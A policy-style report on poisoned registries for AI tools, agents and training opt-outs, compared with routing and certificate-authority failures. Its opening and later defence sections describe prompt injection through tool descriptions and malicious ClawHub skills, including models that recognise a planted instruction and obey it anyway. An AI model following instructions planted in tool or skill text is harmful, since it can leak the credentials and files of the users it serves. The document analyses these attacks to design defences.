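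GPT-4o followed the descriptions in 40% of its trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 85% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 98%. Gemini's visible reasoning sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal, but the model followed them anyway. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The applications contributed to the failure by mostly carrying out whatever the model returned without checking it. That problem may have lasted longer because it doesn't depend on the model.

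Real examples were rare in mid-2025. The researchers found 16 malicious descriptions among 44,499 tools written in Python, and most of the 16 looked like demonstrations. Their search was deliberately narrow and would have missed subtler wording, so 16 is a minimum. Six months later, criminals were using a different registry on a much larger scale.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Users can add abilities by installing "skills", packages of code and written instructions, from a marketplace called ClawHub. A developer needed only a GitHub account more than a week old to publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

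The security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his own OpenClaw agent and validated each finding himself. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of the skills, or 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign. By 16 February, the number of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, though their share had fallen to under 8% because the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

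Most of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video utilities or software updaters. Their documentation told users to first install an extra program, which stole passwords, access keys, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's own software, and a later batch included fake security scanners. Koi did not count victims, so the losses are unclear.

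Other counts differ. VPN Central gives 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677, and Antiy's *ClawHavoc* covers the same campaign under Koi's name for it. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, a security company's research group. The firms took their samples at different times and may have defined "malicious" differently. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that the security firm Snyk found critical flaws that exposed users' credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills. Such flaws can result from carelessness, so this is not a count of malicious skills. Koi sells software for monitoring what employees install and had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, but it also published the names of the 341 skills so others could check them.

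OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they couldn't review so many submissions in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*. They then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every skill. In its announcement, OpenClaw says that ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that the scan finds malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw also warns that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe" and that harmful instructions written in ordinary language won't match any known virus.

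### Ratings for agents on ERC-8004

A registry of ratings can also be poisoned with fake praise for real agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains from their launch until 13 May 2026. Clients who rate an agent can attach evidence that they paid it or gave it a task, but the standard doesn't require this, and almost none of them did.

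| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with no declared payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A review without a receipt may still be honest, since the field is optional. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for signs of payment elsewhere on Base. Only 6.2% of the reviewers there had ever sent the kind of transfer that the usual payment system for agents relies on, so it's unlikely that most of them were paying customers who had left out the receipt.

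The study flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts. This evidence is circumstantial because a company that sets up accounts for its customers could produce a similar funding pattern, so the true share of fake reviewers may be lower than the table suggests. However, the largest groups reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

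Removing the flagged feedback left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no rating. The study could compare scores before and after removal only for agents that still had at least one review. Among these agents, flagged feedback had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. These figures are rough because the registry accepts numbers on any scale. Clients had entered marks out of 5, marks out of 100 and amounts of revenue in the same field, so an average of them may be meaningless.

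Ratings were also cheap to distort. For the median agent, one additional top rating was enough to raise its average to 90 out of 100. Posting a rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than a third of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received 70 cents in payments.

Using the median instead of the average would help a little. One extreme rating can move an average by any amount, whereas fully controlling a median requires about half the ratings. But if the flags are correct, coordinated reviewers supplied all the ratings for most agents on two of the three chains, and no way of combining those ratings would produce a trustworthy score.

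*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026, up from about 173,000 in the earlier study. It proposes limiting how much a client can lose by believing a false reputation. Each agent states how much money it would risk on each agent it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of such statements covers it. If honest agents are willing to risk a total of $20 on a group of fraudsters, they can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any time, however many fake members it invents.

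In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. However, somebody has to choose the trusted agents the system needs at the start, which brings back part of the central authority that ERC-8004 was meant to avoid. Approving a typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is substantial when the median agent on Base had earned 70 cents in total.

### The Celer Bridge theft

Registry poisoning is older than AI agents. On 17 August 2022, thieves took about $235,000 from 32 users of Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. One victim lost $156,000, according to *Celer Bridge incident analysis* (Kacherginsky, 2022).

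Amazon hosted part of Celer's service. The day before the theft, somebody added false entries to ALTDB, a free internet routing registry. The entries made a small hosting company called QuickhostUK look like an authorised route to a block of Amazon's addresses. When QuickhostUK's network announced the block, other networks' filters relied on those entries and let the announcement through, so visitors to Celer's site reached the thieves' copy of it. QuickhostUK may have been a victim as well.

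Holders of internet addresses can publish signed statements of which networks may announce them. Amazon had done so, but this second safeguard also failed. Madory (2022), in *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?*, explains that the thieves disguised their announcement as Amazon's own and that Amazon's statement was broad enough to cover it. He argues that a narrower statement would have led major networks to reject the false route. The hijack lasted about two and a half hours, with interruptions. Amazon began announcing the hijacked address block itself an hour after the hijack ended.

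Du, Izhikevich and colleagues (2023), in *IRRegularities in the Internet Routing Registry*, compared routing registries with the signed statements and found that, where both existed, ALTDB's entries agreed 99% of the time, compared with 61% for RADB, the largest registry. ALTDB held roughly 20,000 entries at the time of the theft, so a couple of false ones would hardly have changed its accuracy. A low error rate shows that a registry is well kept, but it reveals almost nothing about whether somebody has poisoned the few entries worth attacking.

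It's also hard to find poisoned entries by searching for irregular ones. Du and colleagues began with 1,542,724 RADB entries, identified 34,199 as irregular and narrowed these to 6,373 that looked suspicious. Nearly a third of the irregular entries belonged to one legitimate company that leases out addresses and whose records resemble a hijacker's. In an earlier case, false RADB entries helped a network announce addresses of the University of California San Diego for about 45 days. RADB deleted the false record after the university contacted it.

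### Proof of control over a name

The theft would have been harder if ALTDB had required whoever made the entries to prove they controlled the addresses. The five regional bodies that allocate internet addresses can check this because they know who holds each block, but many other routing registries don't check. Striffler's *The IRR Landscape* found that in November 2025 more than 200,000 active routes still had entries only in third-party registries, which leaves them open to conflicting false entries. TC, a third-party registry that enforces strict rules, had data about as good as the regional bodies', so a registry doesn't need official status to keep accurate records.

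The official MCP Registry's login check relies on GitHub usernames. If a publisher abandons a GitHub account and someone else registers the username, the new owner can pass the check. A registry can guard against this by recording the account's permanent ID number along with its username, and by checking again whenever the publisher changes an entry.

Proof of control would have done little to protect ClawHub's users, because the attackers published from accounts they controlled, under names nobody else had taken. It does even less for the illustrator, because controlling an account doesn't show who drew a picture of a lighthouse.

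### Vetting before publication

An operator could review each entry before any system can read it, but the number of submissions makes this difficult. ClawHub gained about 7,800 skills in roughly 15 days, or 520 a day. If each review took half an hour, the marketplace would have needed about 33 people working eight-hour days, and the attackers could have doubled the workload by submitting more.

Automated scans are much cheaper, but ClawHub's run after a skill is published, so an early user may install it before the result arrives. Scans also miss some malicious skills. If a scan caught 95% of the 824 malicious skills Koi counted, about 41 would remain, each with a clean result on its page that might reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. VirusTotal's scan uses a language model, and a hostile skill could contain text meant to mislead that model.

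Approval also goes out of date. A publisher can submit a harmless version, wait for approval and then release a harmful update. Tying the approval to a fingerprint of the exact files solves this for downloaded tools, but not for remotely hosted ones, which can change without a new submission.

A cap on unreviewed skills per new account, like the one Radsch suggests for copyright claims, would be a complement that requires fewer resources. With a limit of ten, the 12 accounts VPN Central counted could have published 120 packages instead of 1,184, and each extra account would have had to wait a week.

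If a permission registry vets entries slowly, an illustrator's drawing will be unprotected while her opt-out waits in the queue. The registry could avoid this by applying lighter checks to anyone who files only a few "forbidden" entries. This would still hinder someone trying to keep a whole subject out of training data, because they would have to file in bulk and face the full checks.

### Curated sub-registries

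A relying system can use a curated sub-registry, a smaller list that somebody has selected from a public registry, instead of accepting everything in the public one. If a bank had limited its agents to 40 tools that its security team had tested, a malicious skill on ClawHub would have reached the agents only if the team had approved it.

Network operators have done something similar by dropping registries that don't check ownership. A message on NANOG (2022), a mailing list for network operators, quotes a notice from the Indian carrier Tata that it would ignore entries created after 15 August 2021 in registries such as RADB and ALTDB. Starting in August 2023, it would ignore older entries too. The policy was in force a year before the Celer theft, but it could protect only networks that relied on Tata's filters, and the thieves' announcement spread through a different carrier.

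Curation moves the vetting to someone with a stronger interest in doing it well, as long as the curator doesn't just copy the public list. It also favours publishers the curator already knows, so a developer with one good tool may never get onto the bank's list. That loss is acceptable for the bank, but the same approach would be much worse for opt-outs. If an AI company honoured only declarations from large collecting societies, it would avoid most poisoned entries but would also ignore opt-outs from illustrators who don't belong to such a society.

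### Treating entries as data

The remaining defence is in the system that relies on the registry. An agent can treat what it reads there as information with no authority to direct its actions. Software outside the model has to enforce this limit, because the tests on tool descriptions showed that a model may notice a suspicious instruction and obey it anyway. Li and Gao recommend that applications verify a model's chosen action before carrying it out. For example, an application might refuse to let a calendar tool trigger the reading of a password file, whatever the tool's description contains.

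This is easiest for a training pipeline, which needs only one of three values for each drawing and can discard the rest of the entry. The value "allowed on terms" is harder to handle because somebody has to read the terms. If the registry offered a fixed set of licences, each with its own code, the pipeline could read a code and a price, and no language model would need to interpret text written by a stranger.

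An agent can learn what a tool does only from its description, so it can't discard descriptions when choosing tools, and a hostile publisher can still influence the choice by exaggerating. The defence is weaker still for skills, because a skill consists partly of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, and installing it is useless if the agent ignores them. The user can, however, restrict the agent's access while it follows them. A skill that summarises videos, for example, doesn't need access to files or stored credentials, but Unit 42 points out that skills on OpenClaw ran with the agent's full authority, which included both.

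This defence also doesn't help when the false part of the entry is the data. The routers that sent Celer's users to the thieves used no language model, and they interpreted the ALTDB entries exactly as the format required. A pipeline that reads only the permission value will likewise act on a false "forbidden" unless it compares the entry with a second source, such as the illustrator's own website.

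## When the trusted authority is breached or errs

An attacker who breaks into a registry operator's systems can do more damage than one who lies to the registry, because they can change or delete other people's entries as well as add false ones. A pipeline can't easily detect the tampering, since the registry's responses still come from the right address with a valid signature. An honest operator's mistake can do similar damage. Careful checks of identity and ownership beforehand offer little protection against either.

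Most of the public evidence comes from certificate authorities, because browser makers and investigators publish detailed accounts of their failures.

### One weak authority among many

Every browser relies on a root store, a list of the certificate authorities it trusts. By default, each authority on the list can vouch for any domain. Even if a bank chooses its authority carefully, a browser would accept a certificate for the bank's domain from any other authority on the list. An attacker who wants to impersonate the bank can therefore target whichever authority has the weakest defences.

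A bank can publish a record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for its domain. Authorities have to check this record before issuing, but browsers don't check it afterwards. The record helps prevent honest mistakes, but an intruder who has breached an authority can ignore it.

Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a breach in any year. The chance that none is breached in a year is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.606, so the chance of at least one breach is about 39%. Over ten years it is more than 99%. Halving either the risk per authority or the number of authorities would lower the yearly figure to 22%.

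These numbers are invented, and real authorities are not equally careful. If 99 of them each had a 0.1% yearly risk of a breach and the last had a 20% risk, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 28%. Removing the last one would reduce that to about 9%.

Suppose each authority may vouch only for its own sector, and each sector contains 1% of all sites. The yearly chance that at least one authority is breached is still 39%, but one breach now exposes 1% of sites instead of all of them. A particular site is at risk only if its own sector's authority is breached, so its yearly risk falls from 39% to 0.5%. But a site whose sector has a careless authority can't switch to another, and an attacker knows which authority to target.

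### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, issued certificates for websites, Dutch government services, and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. The security company Fox-IT investigated a breach of its network. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports that an intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

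DigiNotar found out about the false certificates on 19 July, when a routine test that had stopped working started working again. The test compared the certificates DigiNotar had issued with its administrative records, and the two didn't match. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, discovered more over the following week, and believed by the end of July that they had contained the incident.

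DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's subdomains, including Gmail. For weeks, somebody used it to intercept traffic between Google and its users, almost all of them in Iran, which may have exposed their messages and passwords. The public learned of it on 28 August, 49 days after the first false certificate was issued and 40 days after DigiNotar discovered the breach. A Gmail user had asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's certificates that it didn't run for most sites.

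Fox-IT counted 298,140 IP addresses from which browsers had checked with DigiNotar whether the false Google certificate was valid, and 95% of them were in Iran. The number of victims is uncertain because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers did not make this check.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't be sure they had found them all. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's authorities. Most of the logs were stored on those same servers, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering, so investigators couldn't rule out further misuse just because the logs showed no suspicious entries. The intruder could also have made certificates that software couldn't distinguish from genuine ones. As a result, nobody could safely rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

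The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and an operational director acting for the state took charge of the company that day. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar soon stopped. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Most of the remaining public certificates stayed in use until 1 November, and the Dutch tax administration kept some longer, with extra security measures.

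A permission registry could easily copy the test that exposed the breach by comparing its live entries each night with a separate record of what it had admitted. It could keep that record and its logs where an intruder on the main system couldn't alter them. It could also ignore any entry missing from that record when answering queries. DigiNotar did something similar on 1 September when, on Fox-IT's advice, it changed its status service to approve only certificates on a list of known valid ones. This effectively revoked any false certificates that nobody had found.

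### How Certificate Transparency works

The DigiNotar breach helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the system is meant to expose wrongly issued certificates, not to prevent authorities from issuing them.

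1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a near-final version to several logs that independent organisations run.

2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry soon. The authority usually embeds these timestamps in the finished certificate.

3. When someone visits the site, the browser looks for the timestamps. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs.

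4. The log publishes the entry in a list that it can extend but can't secretly rewrite. Software reduces each entry to a short code, called a hash, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Changing an old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of that hash could detect the change. Proving that one entry is among a billion takes only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

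5. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, search new entries for their domains and complain about any certificate they didn't request.

Because the logs are independent of the authority, they can expose a dishonest authority as well as a careless one. In 2015 Google discovered from the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a test certificate for google.com without permission. But the logs don't help if nobody reads the entries or recognises that one is wrong.

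### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up domain names. From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for it without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it made them for internal testing and entered the wrong address. Most of the domain names on the same certificates didn't exist, which suggests that Fina skipped the usual checks that an applicant controls the names on a certificate.

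Fina revoked five of the certificates within an hour of issuing them, so its staff may have noticed some of the errors at the time. Another stayed valid for 102 days. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused any of the certificates. To misuse one, an attacker would have needed its private key, a way to intercept traffic and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify that.

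The certificates were in the public logs, but the first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitoring service, so it was unusually well placed to catch them, but its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains, because the monitor produced more alerts than staff could review by hand. Staff misjudged two reports from outsiders before acting on a third on 3 September. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that day, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning.

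Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers generally require log timestamps, but most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't, so it would accept a certificate even if the authority left it out of the logs.

Fina also shows that an authority's small size does little to limit the harm it can do. Unmitigated Risk, a blog about web certificates, counted about 201 unexpired certificates from one of Fina's issuing authorities, less than 0.00002% of all issuance. Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't trust Fina, but Microsoft did, which exposed users of Windows and the Edge browser. If Microsoft had trusted Fina only for Croatian domain names, the certificates for 1.1.1.1 would have been useless against those users.

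### eMudhra's weak keys

The Indian company eMudhra caused a more serious problem without any intruder. In April 2025 it created keys for eight intermediate authorities, which sign certificates on behalf of a main one. Each private key should have been a random number too large to guess, but one was the number four. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that eMudhra blamed a flaw in one step of its procedure, and that the problem persisted for 18 months, through two independent audits.

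According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), the weak keys let anyone forge a certificate for any website. Outsiders could work out the private keys from public certificates, as EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) notes. Anyone, including attackers, could therefore have found the mistake before a researcher reported it on 17 October 2026.

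The company said the incident had led to no compromises or data breaches. That is difficult to confirm, because anyone who works out an authority's key can forge certificates without leaving a trace there. On 30 October, Cloudflare was still tracking attempts to exploit the keys and how much of the internet remained exposed (*4 real?*, 2026).

### Why removal is slow and costly

Browsers can block a known bad key quickly. Mozilla received the eMudhra report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. The disclosure page *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) says Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later, and Microsoft three days later.

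Everything else is much harder to reach. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that dozens of products carry their own lists of trusted authorities, and that most organisations don't know where all those lists are. The affected intermediate certificates weren't due to expire until April 2040, so an old device that never checks for revocations could keep accepting forgeries for years.

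Other software also uses Mozilla's root store but doesn't necessarily receive Firefox's list of blocked certificates, so Mozilla removed the whole root that had signed the bad intermediates. Jackson warned that the removal would make some servers unavailable to that software until the servers switched to other certificates. eMudhra initially estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing.

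Removing an authority that hasn't lost control of its keys takes longer. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (27 June 2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress, but did not allege a breach. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) traces the company's problems with Mozilla and other root stores back to 2020.

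Chrome's cut-off came more than four months after the announcement. DigiCert, a competitor that was trying to win Entrust's customers, gives the last acceptable log dates as 11 November 2024 for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. Certificates logged by those dates kept working until they expired.

If Chrome had rejected every Entrust certificate in June, visitors to sites that used them would have seen a full-page warning. The site owners had done nothing wrong, but each would have needed to find another authority and install new certificates at once. Users might also have learned to click through the warnings, which would have made them less safe on other sites. Cloudflare reports that Entrust arranged to keep supplying trusted certificates through another authority, SSL.com, which let customers stay with Entrust.

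Gradual removal is possible because the timestamps come from the logs. An authority writes the start date in its own certificates, so it could backdate new ones to before a cut-off. It can't backdate the timestamps unless the log operators cooperate.

The Chrome Root Program took the same approach to eMudhra's other root in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Chrome rejects certificates under that root if they were first logged after 16 November 2026, but still accepts earlier ones. The team said eMudhra hadn't convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight known keys.

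Larger authorities are even harder to remove. After further problems at Symantec, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, a process that lasted until October 2018. Some changes need a long notice period even when nobody has misbehaved. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives site owners until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on an older type of authority key.

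The threat of removal deters some authorities less than others. Losing browsers' trust helped to bankrupt DigiNotar, but when eMudhra decided to leave the global web-certificate business, it said the business had supplied only 1% of its revenue. A company that runs a permission registry as a sideline would likewise have little to lose by running it carelessly.

### Valid signatures on false photographs

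An authority can also certify something false while all its keys remain secret. In August 2025, Nikon added its Authenticity Service to the Z6III camera and said the service "increases the credibility of images" (Nikon, 2025). Nikon issued each participating camera a digital certificate so that the camera could attach a signed record of a photograph's origin. The service followed a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

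Nikon confirmed a flaw on 4 September, eight days after the launch, and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera's certified key had made the signature, so it was cryptographically valid even though the picture was not a photograph.

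Later that month, Nikon announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued to cameras since the launch. It told customers that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so photographers who had used the service honestly lost their proof too. A cut-off date like the one for Entrust wouldn't have helped them, because there was no earlier period when Nikon's signatures were known to be sound.

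The revocation also had limited effect. Cameras that already held certificates could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Tools for checking C2PA signatures ignored revocations by default, so they still approved the false images. When Horshack made a tool check for revocation, it correctly rejected his images. heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon switched off its own signature checking for all its cameras, while other sites still accepted the false images.

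Canon began rolling out a comparable system for news organisations in May 2026, with trusted timestamps that record when a camera signed an image (Canon, 2026). If a later software update introduced a flaw, checkers could use the timestamps to keep accepting images signed before the update.

A permission registry might accept a signed photograph as proof that the claimant took it. In September 2025, that rule would have let someone register the flying pug image as a genuine photograph. A registry that relies on such signatures would have to check for revocations when it admits an entry and afterwards, and pipelines would need to receive any correction.

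### Which lessons apply to registries of rights

The weakest-authority problem returns when a pipeline consults several registries. If each of ten registries has the same invented 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 4.9%. If a single "forbidden" is enough to exclude a work, an intruder at the weakest registry can keep any work out of training data. If a single "allowed" is enough to include one, the intruder can let any work in. Limiting each registry to one sector would reduce the harm, but creative works don't divide as neatly as domain names. The lighthouse drawing belongs in a registry of illustrations, but a publisher's registry might also cover it once it appears on a book.

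Besides alerting the illustrator to rival entries for her drawing, a transparency log would make recovery from a breach easier. Suppose a registry holds 10 million entries and adds or changes 20,000 a day. If an intruder had access for 32 days, the time between the first intrusion at DigiNotar and its discovery, the operator would have to quarantine at most 640,000 entries instead of distrusting all 10 million. This would work only if pipelines rejected entries that weren't in the log. The log would also have to record deletions, or an intruder could remove the illustrator's "forbidden" entry unnoticed.

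The comparison with certificates doesn't hold for ownership disputes. Cloudflare knew it hadn't requested Fina's certificates, and outsiders could confirm that it controlled 1.1.1.1. Fina didn't dispute this and revoked the certificates within a day. But if the illustrator complains about the fan's entry, the fan can make the same complaint about hers, and nobody can tell from the log who is right.

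This also makes it harder to tell a bad operator from a good one. Outsiders can count the certificates an authority has issued without permission, but to count a registry's false ownership declarations, they would first have to settle who owns each work. They can still judge whether the registry performed the checks its rules require, how quickly it answered complaints, and whether it corrected entries after a court ruling. Google removed Entrust for failures of this kind, without having to show that anyone had been harmed. Audits could also look for such failures, although eMudhra's two audits are a reason not to rely on audits alone.

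The lessons from certificates apply more directly to registries of tools and agents, because a publisher or owner can usually say whether it approved an entry. Arbel and colleagues propose A-corps, legal entities that AI systems would run and humans would own. An A-corp's contract or payment would have legal effect only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. An intruder who could forge these certificates might be able to sign contracts or give away assets in an A-corp's name. A public log of certificates would let the owners spot a forgery, but perhaps only after the intruder had transferred the assets.

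Removing a careless registry could harm the people it was supposed to protect. Website owners have a strong reason to replace a certificate that browsers reject, because visitors see a warning. But an illustrator gets no such signal when a pipeline stops consulting the registry that lists her drawing, and the drawing then looks free to use wherever a missing entry counts as permission. A cut-off date would be safer than full removal, since the pipeline could keep honouring old entries while refusing new ones. If the registry was breached, the cut-off would have to fall before the intrusion, and the illustrator might need to register again elsewhere.

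Someone also has to decide when a registry no longer deserves trust. Browser makers do this for certificates, and they aren't entirely neutral. Google, for example, has its own certificate authority, with 8.88% of the certificates in Unmitigated Risk's table. AI developers would have a more direct conflict of interest, because every opt-out they honour reduces their training material. A developer could call a registry unreliable just because it held too many opt-outs. Even then, the developer might still be legally bound by the registry's genuine opt-outs. If developers had to publish their evidence and give notice, as Google did with Entrust, rightsholders could at least challenge the decision and move their entries before it took effect.

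## Single points of failure

A registry can hold an accurate, verified entry for an illustrator's lighthouse drawing and still fail to protect it if the correct answer doesn't reach the AI system's pipeline. The registry's servers may be down for an hour. An attacker may take over a single account that controls millions of entries. The pipeline may be using a copy that predates the illustrator's latest decision. The operator may run out of money and close, or a court or government may order it to change its answers. Closures are usually permanent, but outsiders may need months to distinguish one from a temporary outage.

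### The Do Not Train Registry

The best-known opt-out registry for AI training seems to have closed. Mat Dryhurst and the musician Holly Herndon founded Spawning, the company that ran it, in September 2022. That December, according to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*, Spawning announced that Stability AI would exclude opted-out works from the training of its next image generator. Dryhurst argued that artists could register their wishes once and Spawning would pass them to every developer. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said he believed the company had no legal reason to take part, so the arrangement rested on goodwill.

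Spawning's search site, Have I Been Trained, let artists look for their pictures in LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.8 billion image links and captions, and mark the ones they wanted excluded from AI training. By March 2023, opt-outs covered 80 million works. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that artists had opted out just over 40,000 of these, about 0.05%, through the search site. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* puts the total at about 3% of the images used for training.

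The registry grew mainly through bulk entries. The EU Intellectual Property Office's *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025) describes how Shutterstock opted out more than 400 million files by registering its web domain, which also covered about 200,000 new images a day. Open Future later wrote of "several million entries", which may be compatible with the Shutterstock figure because one entry for a domain can cover millions of files.

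The opt-out entries listed web addresses and contained no fingerprints of the images. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* acknowledges that each copy of a work needed its own entry, so an illustrator's opt-out would have missed a fan's repost. An address can also start returning a different picture, and the opt-out then covers the wrong work.

At first, anyone could apparently file an entry in Spawning's registry. An Ars Technica article from December 2022, reposted in Creative Collaboration's *Stability AI plans to let artists opt out of Stable Diffusion 3* (2022), describes reporters opting out images they didn't own without an identity check. By 2025, Spawning did some checking by exchanging emails with individual creators, comparing the works they submitted and signing agreements with organisations, but EUIPO calls the process informal and resource-intensive.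 Bitkom's complaint that the registry verified neither identity nor ownership is therefore a little too strong for the later period, though nothing suggests that the checks would have stopped a determined impostor.

Bitkom also calls the registry a "systemic single point of failure" and cites reports of downtime and slow lookups. Bitkom doesn't say when the downtime occurred or how long it lasted, so these reports establish little about the registry's reliability.

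In May 2023 Spawning added ai.txt, a file that website owners place on their sites to say which types of content AI developers may use. It resembles robots.txt, but software is supposed to read it when downloading an image, not when first crawling the page. This matters because developers often start from a list of links that somebody else compiled years earlier. IPTC's */ai.txt*, a count by the news industry's technical standards body, found the file on 4 of 502 news publishers' sites. The files are on the publishers' own servers and don't depend on Spawning to stay online, but they have no effect unless developers' software still looks for them.

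### What became of the promises and the records

In a statement to the US House of Representatives, Stability AI (2023) repeated its promise to honour opt-outs in upcoming releases of Stable Diffusion. Early in 2024, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reported that Stability AI had removed registered images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. The post also names Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, as a partner. EUIPO repeats the claim about Stable Diffusion 3 but cites Spawning. Stability AI probably kept its promise for those two models, but the evidence comes from Spawning, which has an interest in saying so. Neither account gives the number of images removed or covers later models.

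EUIPO found that Spawning earned nothing from opt-outs in its Do Not Train registry, still needed a viable business model and planned to sell training licences through a new platform, Source+. In January 2026 Open Future told the European Commission that the registry no longer appeared to be maintained, that the public could no longer reach it and that Spawning's tools for ai.txt were also gone. An undated catalogue entry, datalicenses.pages.dev's *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, describes the site as "under maintenance" and lists a new feature from September 2025 as the latest update.

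Nobody has publicly explained what happened to the records. Spawning may have deleted them, kept them offline or left copies with its partners. Open Future doesn't mention a closing notice, and Bitkom, writing in the same month, still discusses the registry's downtime as if the service were running. A developer that starts today can't honour the entries, while one that downloaded them in 2024 could continue to honour them but couldn't learn whether anyone had since changed their mind.

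An illustrator who registered in 2023 might reasonably believe that her opt-out still stands. It is unclear whether it has any legal effect in Europe, because no court has decided if a reservation of rights counts as machine-readable when the server that reported it is gone.

Open Future's *Best practices for optout ML training* (2023) argues that opt-out standards and their infrastructure should be a public good, and that nobody with a direct stake should maintain the standard. But public funding can also end, so a registry needs a plan for its own closure. Domain names offer a model. ICANN requires the operators of newer domain endings to deposit copies of their records with an independent company. When the operator of .wed failed in December 2017, Nominet, the British registry, took over as emergency operator. An opt-out registry could make a similar deposit for the cost of some storage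 and a contract.

### An outage in the system that checks permissions

On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services stopped responding to requests worldwide. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks each request against the customer's permissions and usage limits. According to Google's incident report, Google's database copied a new policy with blank fields to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed when reading the policy. Virtual machines that had already started kept running. Some regions began to recover after about 40 minutes, but the Iowa region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

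Cloudflare kept part of its data on Google Cloud. During an outage of nearly two and a half hours, its Access service, which checks employees' identities before letting them into company applications, rejected every identity-based login. Most affected companies had presumably never considered that their logins depended on Google.

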